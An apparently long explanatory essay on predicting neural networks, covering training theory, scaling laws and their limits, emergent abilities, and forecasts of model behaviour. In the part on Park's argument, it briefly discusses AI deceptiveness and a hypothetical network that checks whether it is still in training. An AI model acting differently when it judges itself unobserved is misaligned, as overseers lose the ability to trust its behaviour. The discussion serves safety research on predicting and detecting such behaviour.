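Networks with nonlinear functions become easier to predict when their layers are extremely wide. In a wide layer, many small changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the output. If the starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, then in the limit of infinite width each weight barely moves during training. The output f for an input x is then well approximated by a straight-line formula,

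f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ stands for the starting weights. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

Training a lazy network amounts to linear regression. The network's response to training is fully determined by a table K, the neural tangent kernel, which records how much an update on one example changes the output for another. If the loss is the squared error and the steps are small, the errors on the training examples at time t are e^(−Kt) times the errors at the start.

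This gives the result without following the updates, but it can take more computation than training a modest network. For 50,000 training examples, the table has 2.5 billion entries, and solving the regression exactly takes on the order of 100 trillion operations.

A more serious limitation is that a lazy network keeps the internal representations it had at random initialisation. Ordinary networks learn new ones, which is a large part of why they work well, so the lazy theory often overestimates how much data they need.

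Shrinking the last layer's weights in proportion to 1/width makes the network's weights move further during training, and the network does learn new representations, even in the infinite-width limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* illustrates the difference with a 200-neuron network trained to imitate a three-neuron one. With a small output scale, the 200 neurons turned until they clustered around the directions of the other network's three. With a large output scale, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

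In this second limit, theorists can follow the distribution of neurons instead of each neuron, a form of coarse-graining. They have solved particular cases, but no general formula gives the outcome. The approach also relies on what the paper calls the Discretization Hypothesis, that real networks are noisy approximations of infinite ones. Many theorists believe it, but nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

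### Choosing settings from cheaper runs

Developers of large models rarely need to predict the final weights, but they do need a good learning rate. Finding one by trial and error on the full model would take many expensive runs. The theory of wide networks that learn new representations led to a cheaper method, the maximal update parametrisation (muP), which specifies how the starting weights and learning rates should change with width. The learning rate is η₀ × width^c, where the exponent c comes from the theory and η₀ is found by experiment.

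In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers of different widths. Under the standard set-up, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. Under muP it stayed nearly constant, so developers could find it on a narrow model and use it for a wide one. Each trial on a model 1/16 as wide takes about 1/256 as much arithmetic per token, because the main weight matrices shrink by about that factor.

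The saving applies only to the search for settings, and the large model still needs training. The prediction also holds only if both models are wide enough. The theory describes the limit of infinite width, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

Another rule reduces the number of consecutive updates. In stochastic gradient descent, each update uses a small random batch of examples. If developers double both the batch size and the learning rate and make half as many updates, the course of training stays nearly the same. The network processes just as many examples, so the total arithmetic doesn't fall, but more of it can happen in parallel, which saves time, as in speculative decoding. Beyond a certain batch size, further increases require a lot of extra computation and save little time.

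### Training at the edge of stability

With steps of ordinary size, gradient descent can behave very differently from the smooth equations above. Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature h. Each update with learning rate η multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. For η = 0.01 and h = 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps past the minimum but lands half as far from it. For h = 210, the factor is −1.1, and every jump is 10% larger than the last. The jumps grow whenever h is greater than 2/η, which is 200 here.

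The sharpness of a network's loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three network designs on CIFAR-10, using the whole dataset for every update. Across a range of learning rates η, the sharpness rose during training until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. Dividing 2 by the learning rate therefore predicts the sharpness late in training, even though sharpness depends on all the weights.

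If a network's loss were a true parabola, training at this edge would soon fail. Instead, as the jumps grow, they push the weights towards regions where the valley is wider. The sharpness falls, the jumps shrink, and the sharpness can rise again.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) turns this into a prediction of the whole path, averaged over the jumps. If the weights jump back and forth in one direction with variance σ², the average gradient is approximately ∇L + ½σ²∇S, where S is the sharpness. The smoothed path, which the paper calls the central flow, then follows

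dw/dt = −(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

While the sharpness is below 2/η, there are no lasting jumps and σ² is zero. At the edge, σ² takes the value needed to stop the sharpness from rising. The extra term therefore acts as a penalty on sharpness, and using it doesn't require simulating the individual jumps.

The paper reports that central flows accurately predict the long-term paths of real networks' weights, as well as their loss. The predictions become less accurate as the learning rate increases, and they are generally better for squared error than for cross-entropy, the loss that developers normally use for language models. The method may also fail for networks with ReLUs. It applies to training on the full dataset at every step, while developers of large models use random batches.

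Central flows describe training more simply than the update rule does, but they are not a shortcut. They require so much computation that the paper calls them feasible only for small networks on small datasets.

### The case for a science of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* bases its case for a mechanics of learning on results like these. It has five lines of evidence:

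1. Some simplified networks, such as linear ones, have exact solutions.
2. Limits such as infinite width reveal behaviour that also appears in finite networks.
3. Simple laws describe certain overall measurements, including sharpness and, through scaling laws, the loss of larger models.
4. Researchers can separate the effects of some settings from the rest of training, as muP does for width.
5. Different networks often end up alike.

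The fifth is especially relevant to the unpredictability of weights. In one experiment, image generators with two very different designs produced nearly identical pictures when started from the same random noise. Their weights couldn't be matched one to one, but each network predicted the other's output well. According to the paper, the range of such cases is unclear, and the apparent similarity of two networks' internal representations depends heavily on how one measures it.

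The proposed theory is deliberately limited to coarse statistics and typical cases. The paper calls a theory of individual weights in practical networks "all but hopeless" and acknowledges that most overall measurements don't follow any simple, general law. Its examples are therefore successes selected by researchers who work on such theories, including Jeremy Cohen. These examples show that some of training is predictable, but not how much.

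Some sceptics point out that decades of work have produced no theory. The paper replies that today's networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. This is a reason to keep looking, but not evidence that a theory exists. Other sceptics think large language models are too complicated for a theory. The paper replies that theories of small parts are already useful, which is more persuasive because developers can use muP without a theory of the whole model.

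Others object that a theory of learning needs a theory of data, and the paper agrees that both are necessary. This is a large concession, because the formula for the linear network is useful only to someone who knows s, which comes from the data. For ordinary text, nobody has a comparable list of what there is to learn and how strong each component is.

The paper also accepts that low-level theory won't replace the study of how models behave, and compares their relationship to that between physics and psychology. Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do, but the paper argues that partial theories help now and that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can understand.

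None of these replies deals with computational irreducibility, but the paper's position is closer to Wolfram's than it first appears. Wolfram counts smooth training curves among his pockets of reducibility, but doubts that such regularities will have much to do with what people want to know. The average loss is clearly something people want to know, since developers use it to judge whether a run is going well. It is less clear that smooth loss curves help predict particular abilities and faults, because two models can have the same average loss and make different mistakes.

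## Predicting larger models from smaller ones

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Developers can often predict a large model's loss to within 1% before training it, by training much smaller models and extending a curve through their results.

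### The formula and how to fit it

Researchers call this curve a scaling law. Its simplest form is

L = E + aC^(−b),

where L is the loss and C is the number of operations that training takes. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no reader can always know which word a writer will choose next. The rest, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss. Researchers choose the values of E, a and b that best match the losses of finished runs.

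If b is 0.05, using 10,000 times more compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10,000^(−0.05), or 0.63. If b is really 0.045 or 0.055, the multiplier is 0.66 or 0.60, a shift of under 5%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the shift grows with the logarithm of the factor by which compute increases. The shift is about 2.3% for 100 times more compute and 9.6% for 100 million times more.

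Someone who knew E could find a and b by fitting a straight line, because ln(L − E) = ln a − b ln C. In practice, all three numbers have to be estimated from the same few runs. Suppose runs with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute reach losses of 2.500, 2.294 and 2.131. The formula fits these losses with E = 1.5, a = 1 and b = 0.05, and it predicts a loss of 2.001 for a million units. If an unlucky draw of starting weights had raised the middle loss by 0.005, the fit would give E = 1.25 and b = 0.038, but the predicted loss for a million units would fall only to 1.990.

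The errors in E and b largely cancel out near the fitted runs, so a forecast there can be good even if the fitted constants are wrong. Further away they cancel less well, and at 100 million units the two curves are 0.027 apart. The fitted E is therefore weak evidence of how predictable text is.

Developers can spend compute on more weights or on more text. A version of the law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after one of their models, separates the two:

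L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show how the simpler law follows from this one. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget, more weights mean less text. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other gains nothing, which keeps the two reducible terms in a fixed proportion as the budget grows. The result is b = αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.1, then b is 0.05, and the best use of 10,000 times more compute is 100 times more weights and 100 times more text.

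The Chinchilla law can't hold for every model size and amount of data. As the number of training tokens, D, approaches zero, the predicted loss grows without limit, but a model that has learned nothing and gives 128,000 possible tokens equal probability has a loss of about 11.8. The law also implies that adding weights always lowers the loss, although a network with far too many weights for its data can do worse on new text.

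### Small models can mislead

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their scaling laws that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of training text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues write that the earlier advice left a generation of language models undertrained. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count weights and tune the learning rate.

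Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on models with 268 million. The outcome depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was rough, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would all miss that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger one. A badly tuned small model has a higher loss than it could reach, which distorts the slope of the curve. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, extending the curve a long way compounds small errors.

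### Forecasts that developers made in advance

The best-known forecast is from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the simple formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. OpenAI reports high accuracy and shows the result on a graph, but it kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation.

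OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method needs problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, so it can't predict abilities they lack completely.

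OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A better documented forecast came in 2026 from the Marin Community, an open AI project that publishes its models and training methods. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one model in its Delphi series, reports that the team registered a forecast for the largest model in advance. That model has 25 billion weights and was trained on 600 billion tokens, which took about 10^23 operations. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. It was based on 81 smaller runs, the largest of which used 3 × 10^20 operations, about 1/333 of the large model's total, so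 all 81 together used less than a quarter of the compute of the run they predicted.

Forecast errors look somewhat smaller as percentages of the total loss, because the total includes E. In the example with three runs, the loss falls from 2.131 to 2.001 when compute grows another 100-fold, so predicting no change would give an error of only 6.5%. An error of 0.2% is still very good by that standard.

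*Meta Models* (2026) tested other methods on Delphi's seven larger runs. The Marin team's forecasts had an average error of 0.0182, compared with 0.149 for an ordinary Chinchilla fit to the same smaller runs. An error of 0.01 in the loss means the typical probability of the correct token is off by about 1%. A predictor that started from the Chinchilla fit and learned to correct it using each run's settings cut the average error to 0.0093. However, six of the seven runs were at most 33 times larger than the largest fitted run, and on the biggest run the corrected forecast was off by 0.032. The corrected forecasts also came after the runs had finished, which makes them weaker evidence than registered forecasts.

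Scaling laws also work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to models of jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The fit used the best run for each of 136 combinations of model size and compute budget. Five models trained afterwards, with up to 113 times more compute than the largest fitted run, all came within 0.66% of their predicted loss.

These successes depend on keeping the training recipe and data the same, since changing either can change the curve. The usual error bars don't account for such changes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found in a simulation that standard confidence intervals too often miss the true loss beyond the fitted range, because they assume the formula is correct.

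### Where the exponents come from

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* acknowledges that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. Developers have to measure them. The paper does mention recent progress by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their theory covers the case in which the amount of text limits the model, and it derives the exponent from two properties of the text:

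1. Tokens that are far apart are only weakly correlated, and the strength of the correlation falls with their distance n as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance fluctuations have a size of about 1/√P and hide any weaker correlation. A model can therefore use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
2. Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as n^(−γ).

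Putting the usable distance into the second rule gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). The measured γ for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, is 0.325. If β were 1, 10,000 times more text would let a model use context 100 times longer, which would multiply the reducible loss by 100^(−0.325), or about 0.22.

The predicted exponents closely matched those of small transformers trained on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles. But Cagnetta and colleagues had to train networks on the text to measure γ, because there are too many possible contexts to count directly. The theory also assumes that models quickly learn whatever lies within the usable distance, which the team expects to be false for shallow networks. It doesn't give the exponent for compute, the one developers of large models need most.

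### Why task scores are harder to predict

People usually care less about a model's average loss than about whether it can do a particular task. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row and mistakes on different steps are independent.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

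A forecaster who predicts a success rate of 0.95 per step when the true rate is 0.90 is off by 5 percentage points on each step, but by 25 on the ten-step task. Small models are also little help, because most of them score close to zero on the task. Taking logarithms makes the curve smooth again, since −ln(p^10) is ten times −ln p. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval uses the logarithm of the pass rate, but it still requires the small models to succeed occasionally.

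In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these sudden improvements came from the scoring. A score that counts only perfect answers gives no credit for nine correct steps out of ten. With partial credit, the same models' scores often rise smoothly with size.

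The table supports Schaeffer's reply, but a smooth score is useful only if it can be converted back into the score of interest. The Delphi team first predicts how much probability a model will assign to correct answers, then converts this into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. Below about 10^21 operations, the Delphi models' accuracy stays near chance even though these probabilities improve smoothly.

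### Multiple choice depends on the wrong answers

Partial credit doesn't solve the problem for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

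*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five families of models on twelve tests. For each question, it calculated how closely the result correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the log probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when the result was the correct answer's probability as a fraction of the total for all the available answers, and it fell further when each answer was marked right or wrong.

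The Brier score, a smooth measure that gives partial credit, did no better than the share of probability. This limits Schaeffer's argument from a year earlier, because a smooth measure can remove a sudden jump and still leave the result hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers might find scaling laws for wrong answers as well.

### How often task trends hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. It counted a task as predictable if its score closely followed a straight line when plotted against a simple function of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

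This figure partly reflects the use of straight lines to fit the data. A task with a sudden jump in performance might follow an S-shaped curve, although such a curve is hard to extend before the jump begins. Schaeffer and colleagues, citing the same earlier study, also note that averages over many tasks are more regular than results on individual tasks. An overall score is therefore easier to predict than a single ability.

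Trends can also depend on choices that seem unimportant. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared scores on questions about conversations for models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. In another comparison, scores on a test of common sense rose steadily in one research group's experiments and changed direction in another's. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

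Keeping the training data fixed removes some of this trouble. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a finding that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their designs differ. A developer can then use loss to compare two designs, but can't predict from this finding alone what abilities a model with a lower loss will have.

### The same model with a different random seed

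Most scaling studies train one model of each size. But Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that whether an ability appears can depend on the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained small transformers with hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some runs succeeding and others failing badly.

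This can turn a gradual change into an apparent jump. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%. If a larger model raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, the average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Depending on the seeds, one series of runs might improve suddenly and another steadily. Zhao and colleagues found one abrupt change that was not due to luck. Models with fewer than three layers practically never succeeded, so there seems to be a minimum size for learning the task.

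The two clusters remained when the team replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the choice of scoring can't explain all sudden improvements. A jump in one series of runs also doesn't show the model size at which an ability becomes possible, although the idea of emergence suggests it does.

Training large models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of existing language models and retrained each model with 80 seeds. They used a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of a model with 500 million weights split into two clusters. Runs in one cluster scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while those in the other scored around 25%, the level expected from guessing, or more. A model with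 1.5 billion weights learned the format with every seed. Much of this jump in scores therefore came from learning to give a valid answer rather than from knowing the right one. It is also uncertain how well resetting a few layers imitates training a large model from scratch.

Unlike these results, Jordan's repeated runs of an image classifier had almost the same accuracy. But Jordan tested networks on images like those in their training data, while the addition task required networks to handle longer numbers than any in their training data. For abilities of that kind, a forecast should give both the chance that a run will succeed and the score if it does. The clusters also make even a perfect curve through the averages less useful, since a developer who can afford only one large run gets a single result, which may be far from the average.

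### Learning to predict the curves

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models and used it, rather than an assumed formula, to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. The network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for scaling laws with an S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of models and tasks that were not in its training data.

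The method does better partly because it uses the losses on individual tokens instead of a single average, along with the model's accuracy so far. It is therefore more useful for predicting how a run will continue than for forecasting before the run has begun. With an average error of 2%, it could still be far off on a few tasks. It improves on earlier task forecasts, but it starts from the finding that simple curves often fail and doesn't overturn it.

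### Trends across models

A still coarser approach compares models from many developers, with different designs, data and training methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the score that the better models reach with each amount of training compute. At 10^24 operations, the estimate was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest level of a set of competition maths problems. Such estimates show what a developer could achieve with a given amount of compute, but not what a particular model will achieve. They can also become outdated as training methods improve.

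Other forecasts plot ability against time rather than compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

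Over one year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 6.9 and 17. If a model could handle one-hour tasks, its successor a year later could handle tasks that take between half a working day and two working days. The rates differ only because they are based on different years of the same set of measurements. By comparison, a 10% error in a scaling law's exponent shifts its prediction by less than 5% over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

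Extending METR's line takes almost no computation, far less than the other predictors here. But it works only if companies keep increasing compute and improving their methods at about the same pace, and the line doesn't show whether they will. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so forecasts beyond that length can't be checked properly until it has longer tasks.

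## A language model in use: predicting behaviour in an environment

Researchers use scaling laws to forecast a model's average performance before training it. People who use a finished model have more specific questions, such as whether it will get a particular task right or whether it will ever give a dangerous answer to one of its millions of users. Prediction is harder still if the model is an agent, which acts over many steps by running programs, browsing the web or sending messages. Each action can change the environment, and the environment's response becomes part of the agent's next input.

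### Park's argument from ecology

Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, argued that computational irreducibility will probably keep researchers from predicting advanced AI agents by studying their internals. His argument has five steps:

1. Large neural networks resemble biological systems. Gradient descent is a simple process that creates very complicated structures, and so is evolution.
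2. Ecosystems are computationally irreducible. Park takes this from a 2011 paper by Brian Beckage and colleagues, who contrast ecosystems with the solar system, where a model can give the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through the time in between.
3. An AI agent and its environment form a similar system, so they are probably irreducible too.
4. The most efficient way to predict what the agent will do in an environment is therefore to run it in exactly that environment. Even complete access to its weights offers no shortcut.
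5. If nobody knows the environment in advance, only coarse models based on sound first principles are likely to predict correctly, and they will predict only a few things.

Park's example of a successful coarse model is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. If males were rarer, the average male would have more offspring than the average female, so parents who produced more sons would have more grandchildren, and the ratio would move back towards equality. This reasoning yields a precise ratio without requiring knowledge of particular genes. However, it covers only one trait, and Park considers even one such precise result extremely rare in biology.

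He therefore recommends simple safety measures, such as restricting the actions an agent can take, and testing agents under conditions as secure as those in laboratories for dangerous viruses.

The second step is weaker than it looks. Beckage and colleagues attribute irreducibility to the complexity of ecological communities, the new niches that species create, and the difficulty of stating in advance which features of a niche will matter. The last of these is a lack of information, not irreducibility, because a faster computer won't help if nobody knows which features of a lake will matter to an invading fish.

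Beckage and colleagues also accept that some summaries are predictable. Ecologists may be unable to predict which tree species will fill a particular gap in a forest, but they can approximately predict the forest's overall composition. Beckage and colleagues warn that averaging works less well in an ecosystem than in a gas, because an ecosystem has fewer parts and local interactions matter more.

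In a reply to a reader, Park also cited the same paper's example of a cellular automaton in which changing one starting cell drastically changes the later pattern. The example shows that the automaton is sensitive to its starting state, but so is Rule 90, which has an exact formula.

### What the Human Brain Project shows

Park cites the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate a brain starting from individual neurons, as a cautionary example. By his account, it cost $1.6 billion, and almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it within about a year. He says it made little progress towards a causally accurate model of the brain because of computational irreducibility.

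However, irreducibility rules out shortcuts, not simulation. Rule 30 may well be irreducible, but anyone can simulate it. Researchers can't simulate a brain because they don't know how its roughly 86 billion neurons behave or how its 100 trillion connections link them. The critics whom Park quotes had different objections. Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist, called a larger simulation "radically premature", and others objected that the project had sidelined researchers who study thought and behaviour.

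Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience, suggested in a reply to Park that ordinary mismanagement and hype could explain the failure. He also listed reasons why networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers know a network's exact structure, learning rule and training data. They can read every weight and internal value without error, change any of them, and repeat the experiment on identical copies. A neuroscientist, by contrast, might train mice for months and then record noisy signals from a tiny fraction of their neurons.

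Park had already answered in his essay that better access would speed up research only moderately, since the core problem of irreducibility would remain. This argument is persuasive only if irreducibility is what stopped the brain researchers. If they mainly lacked measurements, access to the weights removes much of the obstacle. Some of it remains, because researchers have complete access to today's language models and can still explain only some of their outputs at the level of circuits.

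### Predicting the result but not the moves

Erik Jenner agreed with Park that nobody can predict an advanced AI's behaviour in detail without running it, but denied that this rules out the important predictions. Someone who roughly knows how AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Jenner imagined a network that had learned chess on its own. If researchers found that it searched through possible moves and gave high values to winning positions, they could guess before it had played a game that it was a good player.

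Predicting that AlphaZero will win takes little computation because a great many sequences of moves lead to the same result. The prediction is also a coarse-graining, since it reduces the whole game to one of three outcomes. It holds for the opponents and rules that AlphaZero was built for, and knowing that a program is good at chess does not help predict what it would do elsewhere.

Beth Barnes objected that Park's argument proves too much, because people are at least as complicated as AI systems, but one can predict a lot about them from their goals, habits, tendencies and knowledge. Knowing an AI system's goals would be especially useful for checking whether it is safe. Richard Ngo, another reader, objected to treating predictability as a yes-or-no property.

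In his replies, Park told Barnes that he completely agreed, and that his main point had been how hard it is to identify someone's intentions even with access to their brain. He accepted that a very lucky researcher could extract important coarse facts from a network's internals. He also explained that he expected interpretability to produce useful results, but slowly.

This position is much weaker than the essay's claim that there is no shortcut based on the agent's internal data. It consists only of a forecast that interpretability will advance too slowly and a warning that its predictions may fail in environments where nobody has tested them. Both concerns are reasonable, but irreducibility alone doesn't establish either of them.

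The main remaining disagreement is whether a trait such as deceptiveness has a simple description inside a network. Park expects it to be spread across many interacting parts, like the genetic basis of sex drive. Biologists learned from behaviour, not from genes, that evolution gave animals a drive for sex rather than a desire for as many offspring as possible, and they still don't know which genes combine to produce it. Jenner described a more hopeful case, in which researchers find the part of a network that checks whether the network is still in training, alter the result, and watch the behaviour change. He called this unrealistically optimistic but thought Park's argument didn't rule it out.

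In cellular automata, the rule determines which summaries are predictable, and an observer can find them only by searching. The same may be true of networks. If so, no general argument about complexity can show whether deceptiveness is one of the predictable summaries.

### Will the model get this question right?

Researchers have tested ways to predict today's models with less computation, mostly from their past behaviour rather than their internals. One of the simplest things to predict is whether a model will answer a given question correctly. A model that gets 80% of a test right has an 80% chance of being right on a question picked at random from that test, but this average doesn't identify which questions it will get wrong.

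Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of a question. The scales cover areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and other sources of difficulty such as how unusual a question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model scored 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales. Each question also had a nineteenth score for how hard its answer was to guess.

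The team then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each one, it trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict the probability of success from the 19 numbers. It scored these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the language model got right received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

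The comparison included two other predictors. One used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the question's words. The other was a language model with 8 billion weights, trained to predict success directly from the question's text. In the averages below, the more accurate of the 15 models count more.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
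| 19 demand scores | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

A benchmark here is a collection of tests, so a new benchmark differs more from the training questions than a new task does. Predictions from the demand scores were somewhat less accurate on unfamiliar material but still much better than guessing, while the embeddings became useless. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about 1 percentage point on average on familiar tasks and about 4 on new benchmarks.

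The drop was larger for models that reason at length before answering. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1, one of these models, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while the AUROC for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length first, fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the drop is partly due to a lack of very difficult questions, because the strongest models still did fairly well at the top of the scales. They also acknowledge that few of their tests involve the interaction and adaptation that agents need.

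Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version later published in *Nature*, reports about 88% prediction accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure may be an AUROC rather than the share of correct predictions, since the preprint gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks.

The method saves less computation than it seems to. Training the random forest took four seconds on a laptop processor, but scoring a question on 18 scales requires a language model to apply 18 sets of instructions. This may well take more computation than having the tested model answer the question once. The method saves more when many models face the same questions, because each question needs scoring only once. The scores also help predict whether an answer will be right, which running the model alone doesn't reveal.

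### Cheaper predictors and stricter standards

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) tested predictors that need little compute. It combined four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with three simple statistical methods, and applied all twelve combinations to 41 language models, for a total of 492 predictor–model pairs. The predictors were trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and had no access to the models' answers.

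Most pairs did about as well as guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7. In Zhou and colleagues' study, even word embeddings averaged about 0.8 on familiar tasks. Part of the gap is probably due to the mixture of questions. With 63 very different tasks, a predictor can score well just by recognising which tasks are hard, whereas on a single test it has to separate hard questions from easy ones of the same kind.

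Pacchiardi and colleagues also used a measure closer to what a cautious user needs. A user who accepts an error rate of 10% can reject the questions on which the model seems most likely to fail until it gets 90% of the rest right. The remaining questions form the region where the model is predictably reliable, and the measure is their share of the total. At a tolerance of 20%, the best pairs of model and predictor kept a good share, as expected, since the best model was already right about 75% of the time. The share dropped drastically at 10%, and was close to zero for every pair at tolerances below 5%. It was also smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the predictors had not trained on, and different pairs did best there.

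This measure can favour a weaker model. A self-driving car that fails at night but detects every pedestrian by day may be safer than one with fewer failures at random times, because the driver knows when to take over.

These results also limit Barnes's comparison with people. Knowing someone's habits helps predict their behaviour partly because people have long experience of other people. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a study in which people did only slightly better than guessing when predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed, and another in which people who had seen models perform some tasks overestimated how well the models would do on others.

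### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may also want to know whether a model will ever do something dangerous. A test that produces 1,000 harmless answers and no dangerous ones is weak evidence that it won't, because the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 dangerous answers in 100,000 requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from each request. Because of random sampling, a request that produces a refusal today may produce a harmful answer on another try. For each request, the team estimated the probability p of the harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it appeared. It then studied how the largest p in a set grows with the number of requests, n. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large n,

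−ln p = A · n^(−k),

where A and k are constants. The team fitted them to the ten riskiest requests in each test set.

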